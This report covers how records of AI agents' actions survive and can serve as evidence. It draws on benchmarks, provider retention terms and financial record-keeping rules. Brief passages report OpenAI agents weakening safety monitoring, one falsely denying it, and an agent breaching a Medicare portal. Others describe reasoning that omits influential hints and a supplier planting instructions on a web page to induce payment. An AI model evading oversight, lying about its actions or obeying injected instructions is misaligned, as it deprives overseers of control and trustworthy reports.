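A complete and honest record may still lack the facts that a tribunal needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how often simple rules miss that problem. The benchmark has 64 invented cases covering eight kinds of evidence, such as tool-call logs, permission tokens and records of an agent's reasoning. Each kind has one case with complete evidence and seven with something missing or contradictory. The approach comes from *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which assesses evidence separately for each question and each fact instead of rating a whole log as good or bad.

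Treating the evidence as sufficient whenever there was a trace (a record of the agent's steps) was wrong in 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. Checking only that the record had a valid format did equally badly. Requiring a ledger entry reduced the errors to 32 cases, or 50%. All three rules failed every time the evidence omitted who had authorized the action or which policy applied, which are the facts in dispute between the firm and its supplier.

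The percentages don't measure how often real logs are insufficient, because Solozobov built 56 of the 64 cases to be insufficient. A rule that accepted every case would have been wrong 87.5% of the time.

Solozobov's scorer, which examines eight properties of each case, never rated insufficient evidence as sufficient. Neither did two simpler checks, one that required four standard kinds of documentation and one that applied a validator designed for the particular kind of evidence. The scorer might still have an advantage because it can identify what is missing, but it was right on only 56% of the individual properties. It was right 25% of the time about which action the agent had requested, been allowed to take or carried out. Using the scorer is safer than assuming that any log is sufficient, but it is far from ready for a tribunal to use in deciding which facts a record can prove.

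Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method, but they describe an experiment that would. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then remove fields, entries or the independent record, and sign the shortened log again. They would count how often an auditor reached the right verdict, correctly answered "undecidable", or reported a violation that had not happened.

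## Experiments on reconstructing an action from incomplete records

By 2030 the manufacturing firm may have only part of its agent log for the supplier payment, perhaps the call to the payment tool and a few of the model's replies. An investigator could try to fill the gaps by running the agent again, reading any reasoning it wrote down, searching the surviving steps for the mistake, or looking for statistical marks in its text. Researchers have tested versions of all four methods, and none comes close to replacing the missing entries.

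### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

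Rerunning a model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its original output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

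The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. A busy server can therefore compute slightly different probabilities from a quiet one, which can change the chosen token when two are almost tied.

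The lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse slowdown on shared servers, where a single request that needs repeatable output can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%. Newer designs reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) mostly avoids the slower calculations by padding batches to a fixed shape, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable calculations with minimal loss of speed.

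These fixes help a later investigator only if the provider was already using them in March 2026. Turning one on in 2030 would make the reruns match each other, but not necessarily the original. Changing the hardware or software can also alter the output, as can changing the number of chips that share the model, unless the calculations account for it.

### What else changes between runs

An agent makes many model calls, and each reply affects what it does next. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed repeated runs on invented financial tasks. On 50 data problems with three runs each, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision every time in 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. (Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a decision in the reply.)

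In one case, a record contained a negative trade price. All three runs ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool that refers a problem to a person. A tribunal might care more about that tool call than about the decision to quarantine.

The outside world changes too. In 2030 the supplier's website will be different, and the usual supplier may have the part in stock again. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies saved responses. A controlled replay has no saved response for any request the agent didn't make the first time.

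A rerun also requires the original model, which the provider may have retired. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This keeps a rerun possible in principle, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to run an old model for a lawsuit, and the weights don't include the serving software or the operator's settings. A firm that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy.

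### Restoring the agent's surroundings

A system restored from a saved state can behave differently from the original run, even when no model is involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each run five times from the saved copy, with a fixed script in place of the agent. The copies had identical hashes, and the five continuations from each copy always agreed with each other. But the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

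The copies did not include how far the original had got through its sequence of random numbers. All five continuations started from the same wrong position, so their results matched but were wrong. Saving the original's position fixed all 24. An expert who reruns the purchasing agent five times could get five identical wrong results for the same reason.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the saved code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the difference was in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When they compared only the databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the documented settings and 70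 with the added resets.

A reconstruction can pass all of these checks and still be incomplete. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check, but the same follow-up program added a row to the playlist data in one of them and was refused in the other. The difference came from login tokens, and the database didn't hold all the information about which tokens were still valid.

The most reliable kind of replay makes no model calls. *Chronicle* (2026) replayed six failures 20 times each, with the software taking every model reply and tool result from the record, and each failure recurred identically every time. This is useful for testing a repair to the software, but it gives a tribunal no independent evidence, because a false entry in the record would be reproduced just as consistently.

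### What a rerun can show

For a rerun to mean much, somebody has to have saved more than the fields that describe the action itself:

- the complete prompt, including the operator's standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools
- the exact model version and the settings that the harness actually sent (some of Khatchadourian's logs listed a temperature of zero when the requests had not set one)
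- every tool result and web page that the agent received
- the state of databases, login tokens and random number generators
- the versions of the harness, the serving software and the hardware.

Even with all of this, a rerun with a model in the loop normally shows what the agent could have done, not what it did. Suppose the disputed payment was a rare outcome, as likely as "New York City" in the Feynman test, at 8 in 1,000. The chance that 100 reruns would all miss it is

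0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

Failing to reproduce the payment would therefore be weak evidence that the agent didn't make it, and even a successful reproduction wouldn't show that anyone had authorized it.

Reruns are much better suited to questions about cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should restore the same state, change only that thing, and let the agent continue. If the firm alleges that the supplier hid instructions on its web page, an expert could test this, provided somebody kept the page, by running the agent 50 times with the saved page and 50 times with the instructions removed. If the agent paid the supplier 45 times with the instructions and twice without them, that would be strong evidence that the instructions could cause the payment.

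### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Reasoning that the model wrote in March 2026, before it requested the payment, is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives in 2030, because it predates the dispute. But it may leave out whatever caused the action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may not apply to an agent from 2026.

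In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related gap when they asked small open models to find the faulty step in a transcript of a failed run. One of them, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of the shorter transcripts, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity found it in 48%. Some of the classifier's advantage came from training on labelled examples. But when the researchers strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attended to the faulty step and the parts that wrote the answer, the model's own score rose to 30%. A model's written answer can therefore omit information that the model holds internally.

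This means that saved reasoning can point to a possible influence on an action but can't rule one out. If the saved text includes "the page lists this supplier as pre-approved", the investigator knows to look at the page. But the page may still have influenced the payment even if the text never mentions it.

Designers disagree about whether to keep records of an agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude them from the Agent Flight Recorder because their form varies between providers and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging them. Solozobov's benchmark includes them among its eight kinds of evidence. The contract and privacy objections are serious, but the variation in form matters less because an investigator can read inconsistently formatted text. An operator that is allowed to keep the reasoning should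 probably do so, but store it apart from the record of actions and treat it as a source of leads.

### Finding the faulty step

When a long trace survives, a model can search it for the error that made the run fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. The model must find the decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for naming the step.

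Labelling the failures was hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first answers. They settled the uncertain ones by discussion, so a model that disagrees with a label isn't always wrong.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. In the table, Who&When Pro is a larger successor, and DeFA is a method that first maps how each step used the results of earlier steps, then picks the error.

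| Test | Best score for the agent at fault | Best score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original 2025 results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Five commercial models, shorter traces (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Five commercial models, longer traces (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| DeFA on Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA on part of Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The commercial models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The shorter traces averaged nine steps and the longer ones 29. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 longer traces, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

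The 80.3% figure is the least relevant to a real dispute. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro's creators put a deliberate error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. One model, simply given the whole trace and asked for the faulty step, was right 17.9% of the time on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also reports cues in Who&When Pro that reveal the labels.

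For natural failures, the best current methods correctly identify the step that caused the failure about half the time. They score higher at identifying the responsible agent, but that would not help the manufacturing firm, which had only one purchasing agent. A more complete trace should help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that full execution records significantly improved the results and that replaying the run improved them further.

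A correct answer on these benchmarks might not settle who was to blame either. Suppose an agent misread a price, chose the wrong supplier as a result, and then skipped a check that would have caught the problem. If correcting any one of these errors would have prevented the payment, the benchmark's correct answer is the misread price because it came first, but a tribunal might reasonably blame the skipped check.

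### Marks left in the text

If the log is gone and only the agents' text survives, an auditor may still be able to tell which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called implicit execution tracing. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens the agent writes. A reader wouldn't notice the change, but an auditor who has the keys can move a window along the text, score each stretch against every key, and find the points where one agent took over from another.

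In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best method that didn't use marks assigned 73 to 77% correctly, so the marks improved accuracy, but most tokens could be attributed correctly without them.

Finding the agent at fault was much harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from the Who&When transcripts and asked a model which agent had caused the failure. The model was right 21.5 to 24.5% of the time with the marks and at most 4.2% of the time without them. When the names were left in, it was right 35 to 54% of the time on unmarked transcripts.

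The method works only if the agents used it when they wrote the text, and somebody has to keep the list of keys for as long as a dispute might arise. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks. The researchers did not test the method against forgers, and if the firm held the keys, it could presumably produce new text in 2030 with the right marks.

The marks would be of little use in the supplier dispute even if they survived, because a payment instruction is mostly a name, an account number and an amount, which leaves almost no choice of words to carry a mark. Nian and colleagues also accept in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of tracing cannot check whether an action followed a policy or repair an altered record, and they don't regard it as a substitute for good logging.

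## What agent operators and model providers keep today

Few firms expect a dispute over any particular payment, so which records survive until 2030 depends largely on default settings from 2026. The agent software determines what is logged, and the model provider's terms determine how long the provider keeps a second copy.

### What agent software saves

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen frameworks for building or running agents and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks keep an append-only log, where entries can be added but not changed or removed, but the software being checked writes that log. One of the three adds a checksum, which the same software computes.

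The other thirteen frameworks may still save a lot. The audit gave no credit to frameworks that save sessions only so that users can resume them, or to frameworks that rewrite past entries in normal use. A firm using one of the thirteen could have a detailed account of the supplier payment, but the supplier would have no way to check it.

The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each framework and judge it three times, and they used the majority verdict. The model was given one definition at a time, was not told what result the researchers expected, and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. Another model then searched for places the first might have missed and found the third append-only log. A model from a different vendor repeated the audit, reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks, and also found no record that an outsider could check.

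The human check was weaker. Two people re-judged 33 verdicts about other features and agreed with 26 (79%). The team had required 80% in advance, so it dropped its claims about those features. None of the 33 verdicts concerned checkable records, so the main result depends on the models' reading. But the code is public, and anyone could refute the result by pointing to one checkable record.

The audit covers open-source software, most of it for programming, and ten of the sixteen versions date from August 2026. It leaves out Claude Code, which is widely used, because its source is not public. It also covers only the software's default behavior. An operator can add a second writer, and some tools include protection that users have to turn on. Dai and colleagues mention Dapr, a system for running workflows, which added tamper detection in June 2026 but left it off by default.

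Most ordinary records are probably accurate. The team compared 365 unaltered records with its outside ledger and found that 33 of them (9%) would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### How long providers keep their copies

The table shows the main terms that three model providers published in late 2026.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API calls | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days (Google Cloud) |
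| Agents that the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | Seven days for the Deep Research agent |
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default |
| Audit logs for business customers | 30 days | Six years | Log of API calls is off by default |

The purchasing agent probably used an API, the connection through which a firm's own software calls a model. OpenAI logs API prompts and replies to detect abuse, and may keep them longer than usual if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Its main interface for agents, the Responses API, also stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer opts out. For a payment on 31 March 2026, both copies would normally be gone by early May.

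Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that Anthropic will by default delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says that the company doesn't retain them by default, except for its most capable models. The two statements are compatible if 30 days is a maximum, but a firm that needs a copy after three weeks can't rely on Anthropic still having one.

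Google keeps the least. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, it may log prompts that a safety classifier flags, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Customers can also choose to log requests and responses to their own database. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, another interface, for multi-turn conversations, stores those conversations unless the customer opts out. Google's separate service for developers has had a longer retention period. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists 55 days for prompts, context and outputs.

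Who keeps the records, and on what terms, depends on the seller as well as the model. If a firm buys an OpenAI flagship model through Google Cloud, Google holds the 30-day log, and the firm's existing deletion arrangement with OpenAI doesn't carry over. Anthropic's terms cover Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon's apply on Bedrock. Someone investigating in 2030 would first have to find out which company had handled the call.

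Records of agent runs that look dangerous are kept the longest. If Anthropic's misuse classifier flags a conversation, the company may keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A mistaken payment to an ordinary-looking supplier is unlikely to trigger that classifier, so the record of it probably won't be kept as long.

Providers usually keep consumer chats longer than API calls because the user controls the chats. After a user deletes a chat, both OpenAI and Anthropic aim to remove it within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* lists exceptions for legal and security needs, and for chats already separated from the account. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?*, but such a copy would be hard to find in a lawsuit about one person's purchase.

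Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, so users can lose chats they never chose to delete. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lets users choose three months, 36 months or no limit instead. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but it disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

### When the provider keeps nothing

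Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering a request. Organizations that handle health or financial data often want this, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer it by arrangement.

In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including from customers who had zero data retention for other models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was relaxing the requirement after businesses objected. Eligible customers can now use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data needed for safety checks in the customer's own storage. Other customers must still accept 30-day retention for models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

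OpenAI announced a similar system in August. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for signs of misuse across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. Either the customer holds the prompts and replies, or OpenAI holds them encrypted with a key that only the customer has.

If the firm holds these records, the supplier is no better off than with the agent log, because the firm controls both. An encrypted copy on OpenAI's servers could be better evidence, because the firm would find it harder to change. However, the firm could still destroy the key, and OpenAI's announcement sets no period for keeping the copy.

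Zero data retention also leaves an honest operator without a provider's copy to back up its log. Suppose the firm's log shows that the employee approved the supplier, and the employee says someone added the approval later. A matching copy at the provider would have settled the dispute in the firm's favor.

Some firms may have more evidence than they realize. OpenAI's and Anthropic's hosted agents don't qualify for zero data retention, so their transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Anthropic makes an exception for agents that customers host themselves. If the manufacturing firm had used a hosted agent for purchasing, the full transcript could still be on the provider's servers in 2030. The table shows who would have trouble proving their case under each setting.

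| Setting | Who controls the surviving record | Who may be left without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider deletes its copy after 30 days | The operator | Anyone who discovers the problem later and doubts the operator's log |
| Zero data retention | The operator, from the first day | The supplier, the employee, and an honest operator whose log is challenged |
| Provider hosts the agent and keeps its transcript | The operator, who can delete it | The employee and the supplier |
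| Consumer chat kept until deletion | The user | A shop that says the user approved a purchase |
| Consumer chat deleted after 18 months | Often nobody | A user who never approved the purchase |

### Audit logs for business customers

Providers also sell access to audit records through a compliance interface, which a firm's security or legal staff can search. OpenAI gives business and education customers an append-only log but keeps it for only 30 days, so customers that want the records for longer have to keep downloading them. A firm that sets up the downloads in advance could have records for the full period of a contract claim, but a firm that starts only when a dispute arises years later can't recover the older records.

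Anthropic keeps its main business log, the Activity Feed, for six years, about as long as a party has to bring a simple contract claim in England. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that recording starts only when the customer first enables the compliance interface. The interface also leaves out prompts and replies from software that connects with an API key, as the purchasing agent probably did. The firm could therefore have no record of what it asked the model to buy, even if it had six years of records showing who changed its account settings.

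If the employee had instead used one of Anthropic's own agent products, the transcript would preserve both the sentence in which the employee asked for a part and the agent's request to pay. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts that combine prompts, replies and tool activity in a single record. For sessions on employees' own machines, the default retention period is six years.

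The transcripts omit images, tool definitions, the model's reasoning and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). An expert would need most of these to rerun the agent. The firm can also shorten the retention period, and the interface then immediately stops returning older messages. Lengthening the period again doesn't restore expired messages. A firm that shortened the period after receiving a complaint could therefore lose the messages in dispute.

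Even a careful export may miss records. Anthropic's interface returns no total count or checksum for a list of records, so Anthropic advises customers to note where each export began and ended and how many records it contained. For a legal chain of custody, it recommends storing the source, the query, the time and a hash of each record. Because the customer computes those hashes, they would still need anchoring.

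Only the customer's administrators can use these interfaces. A supplier would have to ask the firm for the records or get a court order. Copies on an employee's computer may help. Anthropic notes that Claude Code keeps local transcripts in plain text, so anyone with access to the computer could edit them.

### Laws that require logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that puts the system on the market to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the organization that uses it. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

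These duties apply only to logs under each organization's control, so an operator need not keep a log that only its software vendor holds.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 introduced the delay that Zhao reports. The delay lasts until December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for Annex I products, such as machinery. An ordinary purchasing agent falls into neither group, so the Act would not have protected the record of the March 2026 payment even if it had applied in full.

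The Act would cover a hiring agent. Suppose one rejects an applicant in January 2028, and she learns in September that the agent may have misread her qualifications. An employer that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the relevant entries in July. The applicant could argue that six months was too short for a system that makes hiring decisions, but the Act doesn't say how much longer would have been appropriate.

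California sets a longer period for the same kind of decision. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data the systems used and the results they produced. In California, the applicant's employer would still be required to have that data in September. The rule covers only employment, and it doesn't require an independent party to write the records, so the applicant would depend on the employer's account.

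### Records of US government agencies

US federal agencies may not destroy a federal record without an approved schedule. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026), whether AI material counts as a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, sharing it with others or saving it in the agency's own systems, so using an AI system doesn't automatically create a record.

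An agency's log of its employees' AI use is probably not a record while it sits unused in the AI system, but it becomes one if the agency captures it for an investigation. This is a poor way to preserve evidence, because the agency may have deleted the log as a non-record before an investigator looks for it. A copy held by the company behind ChatGPT or Claude doesn't count as received by the agency unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it for official use.

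Agencies may keep even qualifying material only briefly. The National Archives lets them destroy "transitory" records, which are needed for less than 180 days and not for financial or legal obligations, when they no longer need them. Agencies may also destroy "intermediary" records, which are used to create a later record, as soon as they have produced that later record.

If the agency applied the rule on intermediary records to a purchasing agent, it could lose most of the evidence. It would keep the final purchase order, but it might treat the prompts and search results that led to it as intermediary and delete them. The order would show what the agency bought but not whether anyone had asked for it.

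An agency could reach the opposite conclusion, because its records policies must also protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by its work. The memo leaves the decision to each agency. The memo's five examples of common AI use are research, summarizing, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising documents, and none involves an agent that spends money or changes data. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

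### Two incidents at OpenAI

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and Information Age reported that the government was not told until September. Any government investigation after that had to use records at least two months old. OpenAI supplied the model and operated the agent, so it could decide how long to keep its own records. If an ordinary customer had been running the agent under the 30-day default, the model provider's copy would probably have been deleted by then. The portal's access logs, if they survived, could provide evidence independent of OpenAI of which data the agent reached, but only OpenAI's records could show the instructions it was following.

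OpenAI also reported in October that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases. According to ABC News, one of the agents falsely denied having done so. OpenAI must have had other evidence to know that the denial was false, such as a record of the commands the agent ran or of the changed settings. OpenAI held that evidence, so an outsider would have needed its cooperation to check the report.

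## What financial record-keeping rules have shown

US stockbrokers must follow federal record-keeping rules instead of relying on default settings. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* recounts that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first told them which records to make and preserve in 1935. Finance has therefore had compulsory records for far longer than anyone has run AI agents, and the rules now cover trades placed by software as well as by people.

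### Which records, and for how long

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, must make. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them. The main record is the blotter, a daily list of every trade and movement of cash. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry body that examines most US brokers. According to its *Books and Records Requirements Checklist for Broker Dealers* (2022), the blotter must show the account, security, amount, price, date and other party for each trade.

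The periods below come from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, as in force in July 2026. The last column compares them with the supplier dispute.

| Broker's record | Minimum period | Nearest equivalent for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blotter | Six years | The list of payments |
| Order ticket, with the customer's instruction and its time | Three years | The employee's request for a part |
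| Business messages sent and received | Three years | Emails to the supplier, and perhaps prompts |
| Powers of attorney and resolutions letting someone act for a company | Three years | The grant |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | Three years after the manual goes out of use | The purchasing policy |
| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes | The terms of the agent's account |

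Firms must keep the blotter, tickets and messages in "an easily accessible place" for the first two years. A branch office can hold them if it agrees to send them to the main office within 36 hours of a regulator's request, according to FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*.

These rules cover several things that agent logs often omit, including the original instruction, proof of authority and old versions of the policy, but they require some records to be kept longer than others. If the manufacturing firm had been a US broker, it would have had to keep the blotter entry for the March 2026 payment until 2032, but could lawfully have discarded the ticket and the proof of authority in 2029. Some proof of authority might survive longer as part of the account terms. The supplier dispute is about authority, so in 2030 even a compliant broker might be able to prove only that it had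 paid.

The SEC also lets firms regenerate some records instead of storing them. A broker does not have to keep its reports on unusual account activity if it can reproduce them on request for eighteen months. If changes to its computer system mean that an old report no longer comes out the same, the broker must explain the changes or hand over the settings it used. This works for a database query but not for a language model, so the model's operator would need to keep its output.

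### Write-once storage and the audit-trail alternative

When the SEC first accepted electronic storage in 1997, it worried about forgery and required a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). According to the law firm Davis Polk, brokers' business data changed constantly, so they kept one set of records for daily work and a second, write-once set for regulators. The firm says brokers typically answered regulators' requests from the ordinary set unless told otherwise. The write-once set was still there if somebody suspected tampering, but routine requests didn't test whether the two sets agreed.

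In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, which brokers could use from 2023. A broker may now keep its records in an ordinary system if that system maintains a complete time-stamped audit trail for the whole retention period. As the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains, the trail must hold four things:

- every modification or deletion of a record, or of any part of it
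- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record
- the identity of the person who did so, if applicable
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

Suppose a clerk changes a trade from 480 shares to 4,800. Under write-once storage, the original entry stays and the correction is added as a new entry. Under the audit-trail alternative, the system can display 4,800, but it must be able to show who changed the number, when, and what it was before. The SEC doesn't prescribe a method, so a firm could use hash chains to help meet the standard.

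Whichever option the broker chooses, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. An examiner would still need records from the other side of a trade to find one that nobody entered.

Someone must also promise regulators access to a broker's records. Before the amendments, a broker had to hire an outside party who could download the records and who promised in writing to supply them if the broker didn't. Now a senior executive can sign instead, and can name up to two deputies and three technical specialists. This addressed brokers' worry that giving an outsider access created a security risk, but it also removed the requirement to involve someone with no stake in the broker's disputes.

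Cloud companies had trouble with a separate undertaking because they often held only encrypted data that they could not show to anyone. They can now promise to help regulators and not obstruct them, provided the broker can reach its records without the cloud company's help. The promise also covers a trustee who liquidates a failed broker. Some providers still refuse to sign, according to the securities industry's trade association, which wants the SEC to drop the requirement (SIFMA, 2025).

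All these undertakings benefit regulators and give customers and suppliers no right to inspect anything. But an ordinary firm could, at very little cost, name a person who can retrieve an agent's log and a deputy in case that person leaves.

### Clocks and the order of events

European Union rules cover trading algorithms in more detail. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, a high-frequency trading firm must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order it places, including cancelled ones, for five years. Firms must also keep recorded phone calls and electronic messages about orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

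Two of the EU's requirements would suit AI agents well. When an algorithm makes a trading decision, the firm's records must identify the algorithm. The firm must also log each material change to its trading software, including who made it, who approved it and when. If agents' records met the same requirements, a tribunal could find out which version of an agent was running on a given day, even if nobody could still run that version.

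The EU's 2017 technical standards also limited how far a firm's clock could drift from official time. The limit was 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades agreed by voice. In 2025 the EU replaced those clock standards as part of reforms that required more kinds of firms to keep their clocks synchronised.

Clock error can make it unclear which of two events came first when different systems recorded them. If one clock may be wrong by up to *a* and the other by up to *b*, the time-stamps show the order only if they differ by more than *a* + *b*.

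Suppose a broker's log shows that it sent a cancellation at 10:00:00.030, and the exchange's log shows that the order traded at 10:00:00.060. The cancellation appears to have gone out 30 milliseconds before the trade. The main US audit trail has allowed brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds and exchanges' clocks by up to 0.1 milliseconds. The broker could therefore have sent the cancellation at any time from 9:59:59.980 to 10:00:00.080, so we can't tell from the logs whether it did so before the trade. If both clocks were accurate to 0.1 milliseconds, the combined error would be at most 0.2 milliseconds, and the 30-millisecond gap would show that the cancellation went out first.

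Even then, it might have arrived too late. The exchange's record of its arrival would show whether it did, because the same clock would have timed both events.

Records of what agents did seldom need timestamps accurate to the microsecond. Suppose a firm's authorization server records that a manager withdrew an agent's permission at 14:02:05, and the payment gateway records a payment by the agent at 14:02:08. If each clock could be wrong by two seconds, the combined error could be up to four seconds, which is longer than the gap between the two events, so their order is uncertain. Ordinary clock synchronization over the internet would normally be accurate enough to establish the order, as long as both systems used it and recorded that it was working.

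### One trail for the whole market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The trading records existed, but they were spread across many exchanges and brokers in different formats. The SEC and the US derivatives regulator took almost five months to publish their joint account of the crash.

The SEC proposed a single database within three weeks of the crash and adopted the rule for it in 2012. Brokers did not start reporting to the database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, until 2020. Exchanges and brokers each report their part of an order's history, from arrival to execution or cancellation, and the system links the parts. If a broker reports sending an order that the exchange never reports receiving, the mismatch shows up. Each firm's account can therefore be checked against another party's records, even if no one expected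 a dispute when the records were made.

The Consolidated Audit Trail has been expensive. Its 2025 budget was initially about $249 million, according to an SEC order of March 2026, and earlier savings had already cut that to $188 million, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*. The March order is expected to save another $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Some of the savings come from keeping less data. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) explains that the trail no longer has to keep data past that age. For a trade in 2026, the shared record may therefore disappear about three years before the broker's own blotter does.

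The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), dated 13 January, also greatly reduced the personal information that the trail collects. Firms no longer have to report customers' names, addresses, birth years or Social Security numbers, and the operator must arrange for the stored customer data to be deleted, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*. An earlier SEC notice estimated that dropping names, addresses and birth dates would save only $7 million to $9 million a year. The case for the change therefore rests mainly on privacy, because a database of everyone who trades shares is an obvious target for thieves.

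The audit trail still identifies customers by code, and brokers still hold their details, so regulators can find a suspicious pattern first and then ask the broker for the name. Brokers were unsure how regulators would make these requests. SIFMA's *Notice of Filing of Amendment to the NMS Plan Governing the CAT*, which comments on a cost-cutting plan, calls this SIFMA's biggest concern. The arrangement also depends on the broker, or a successor, still having the name. A shared record of agents' payments could work the same way, with codes in the shared copy and the names held by each operator.

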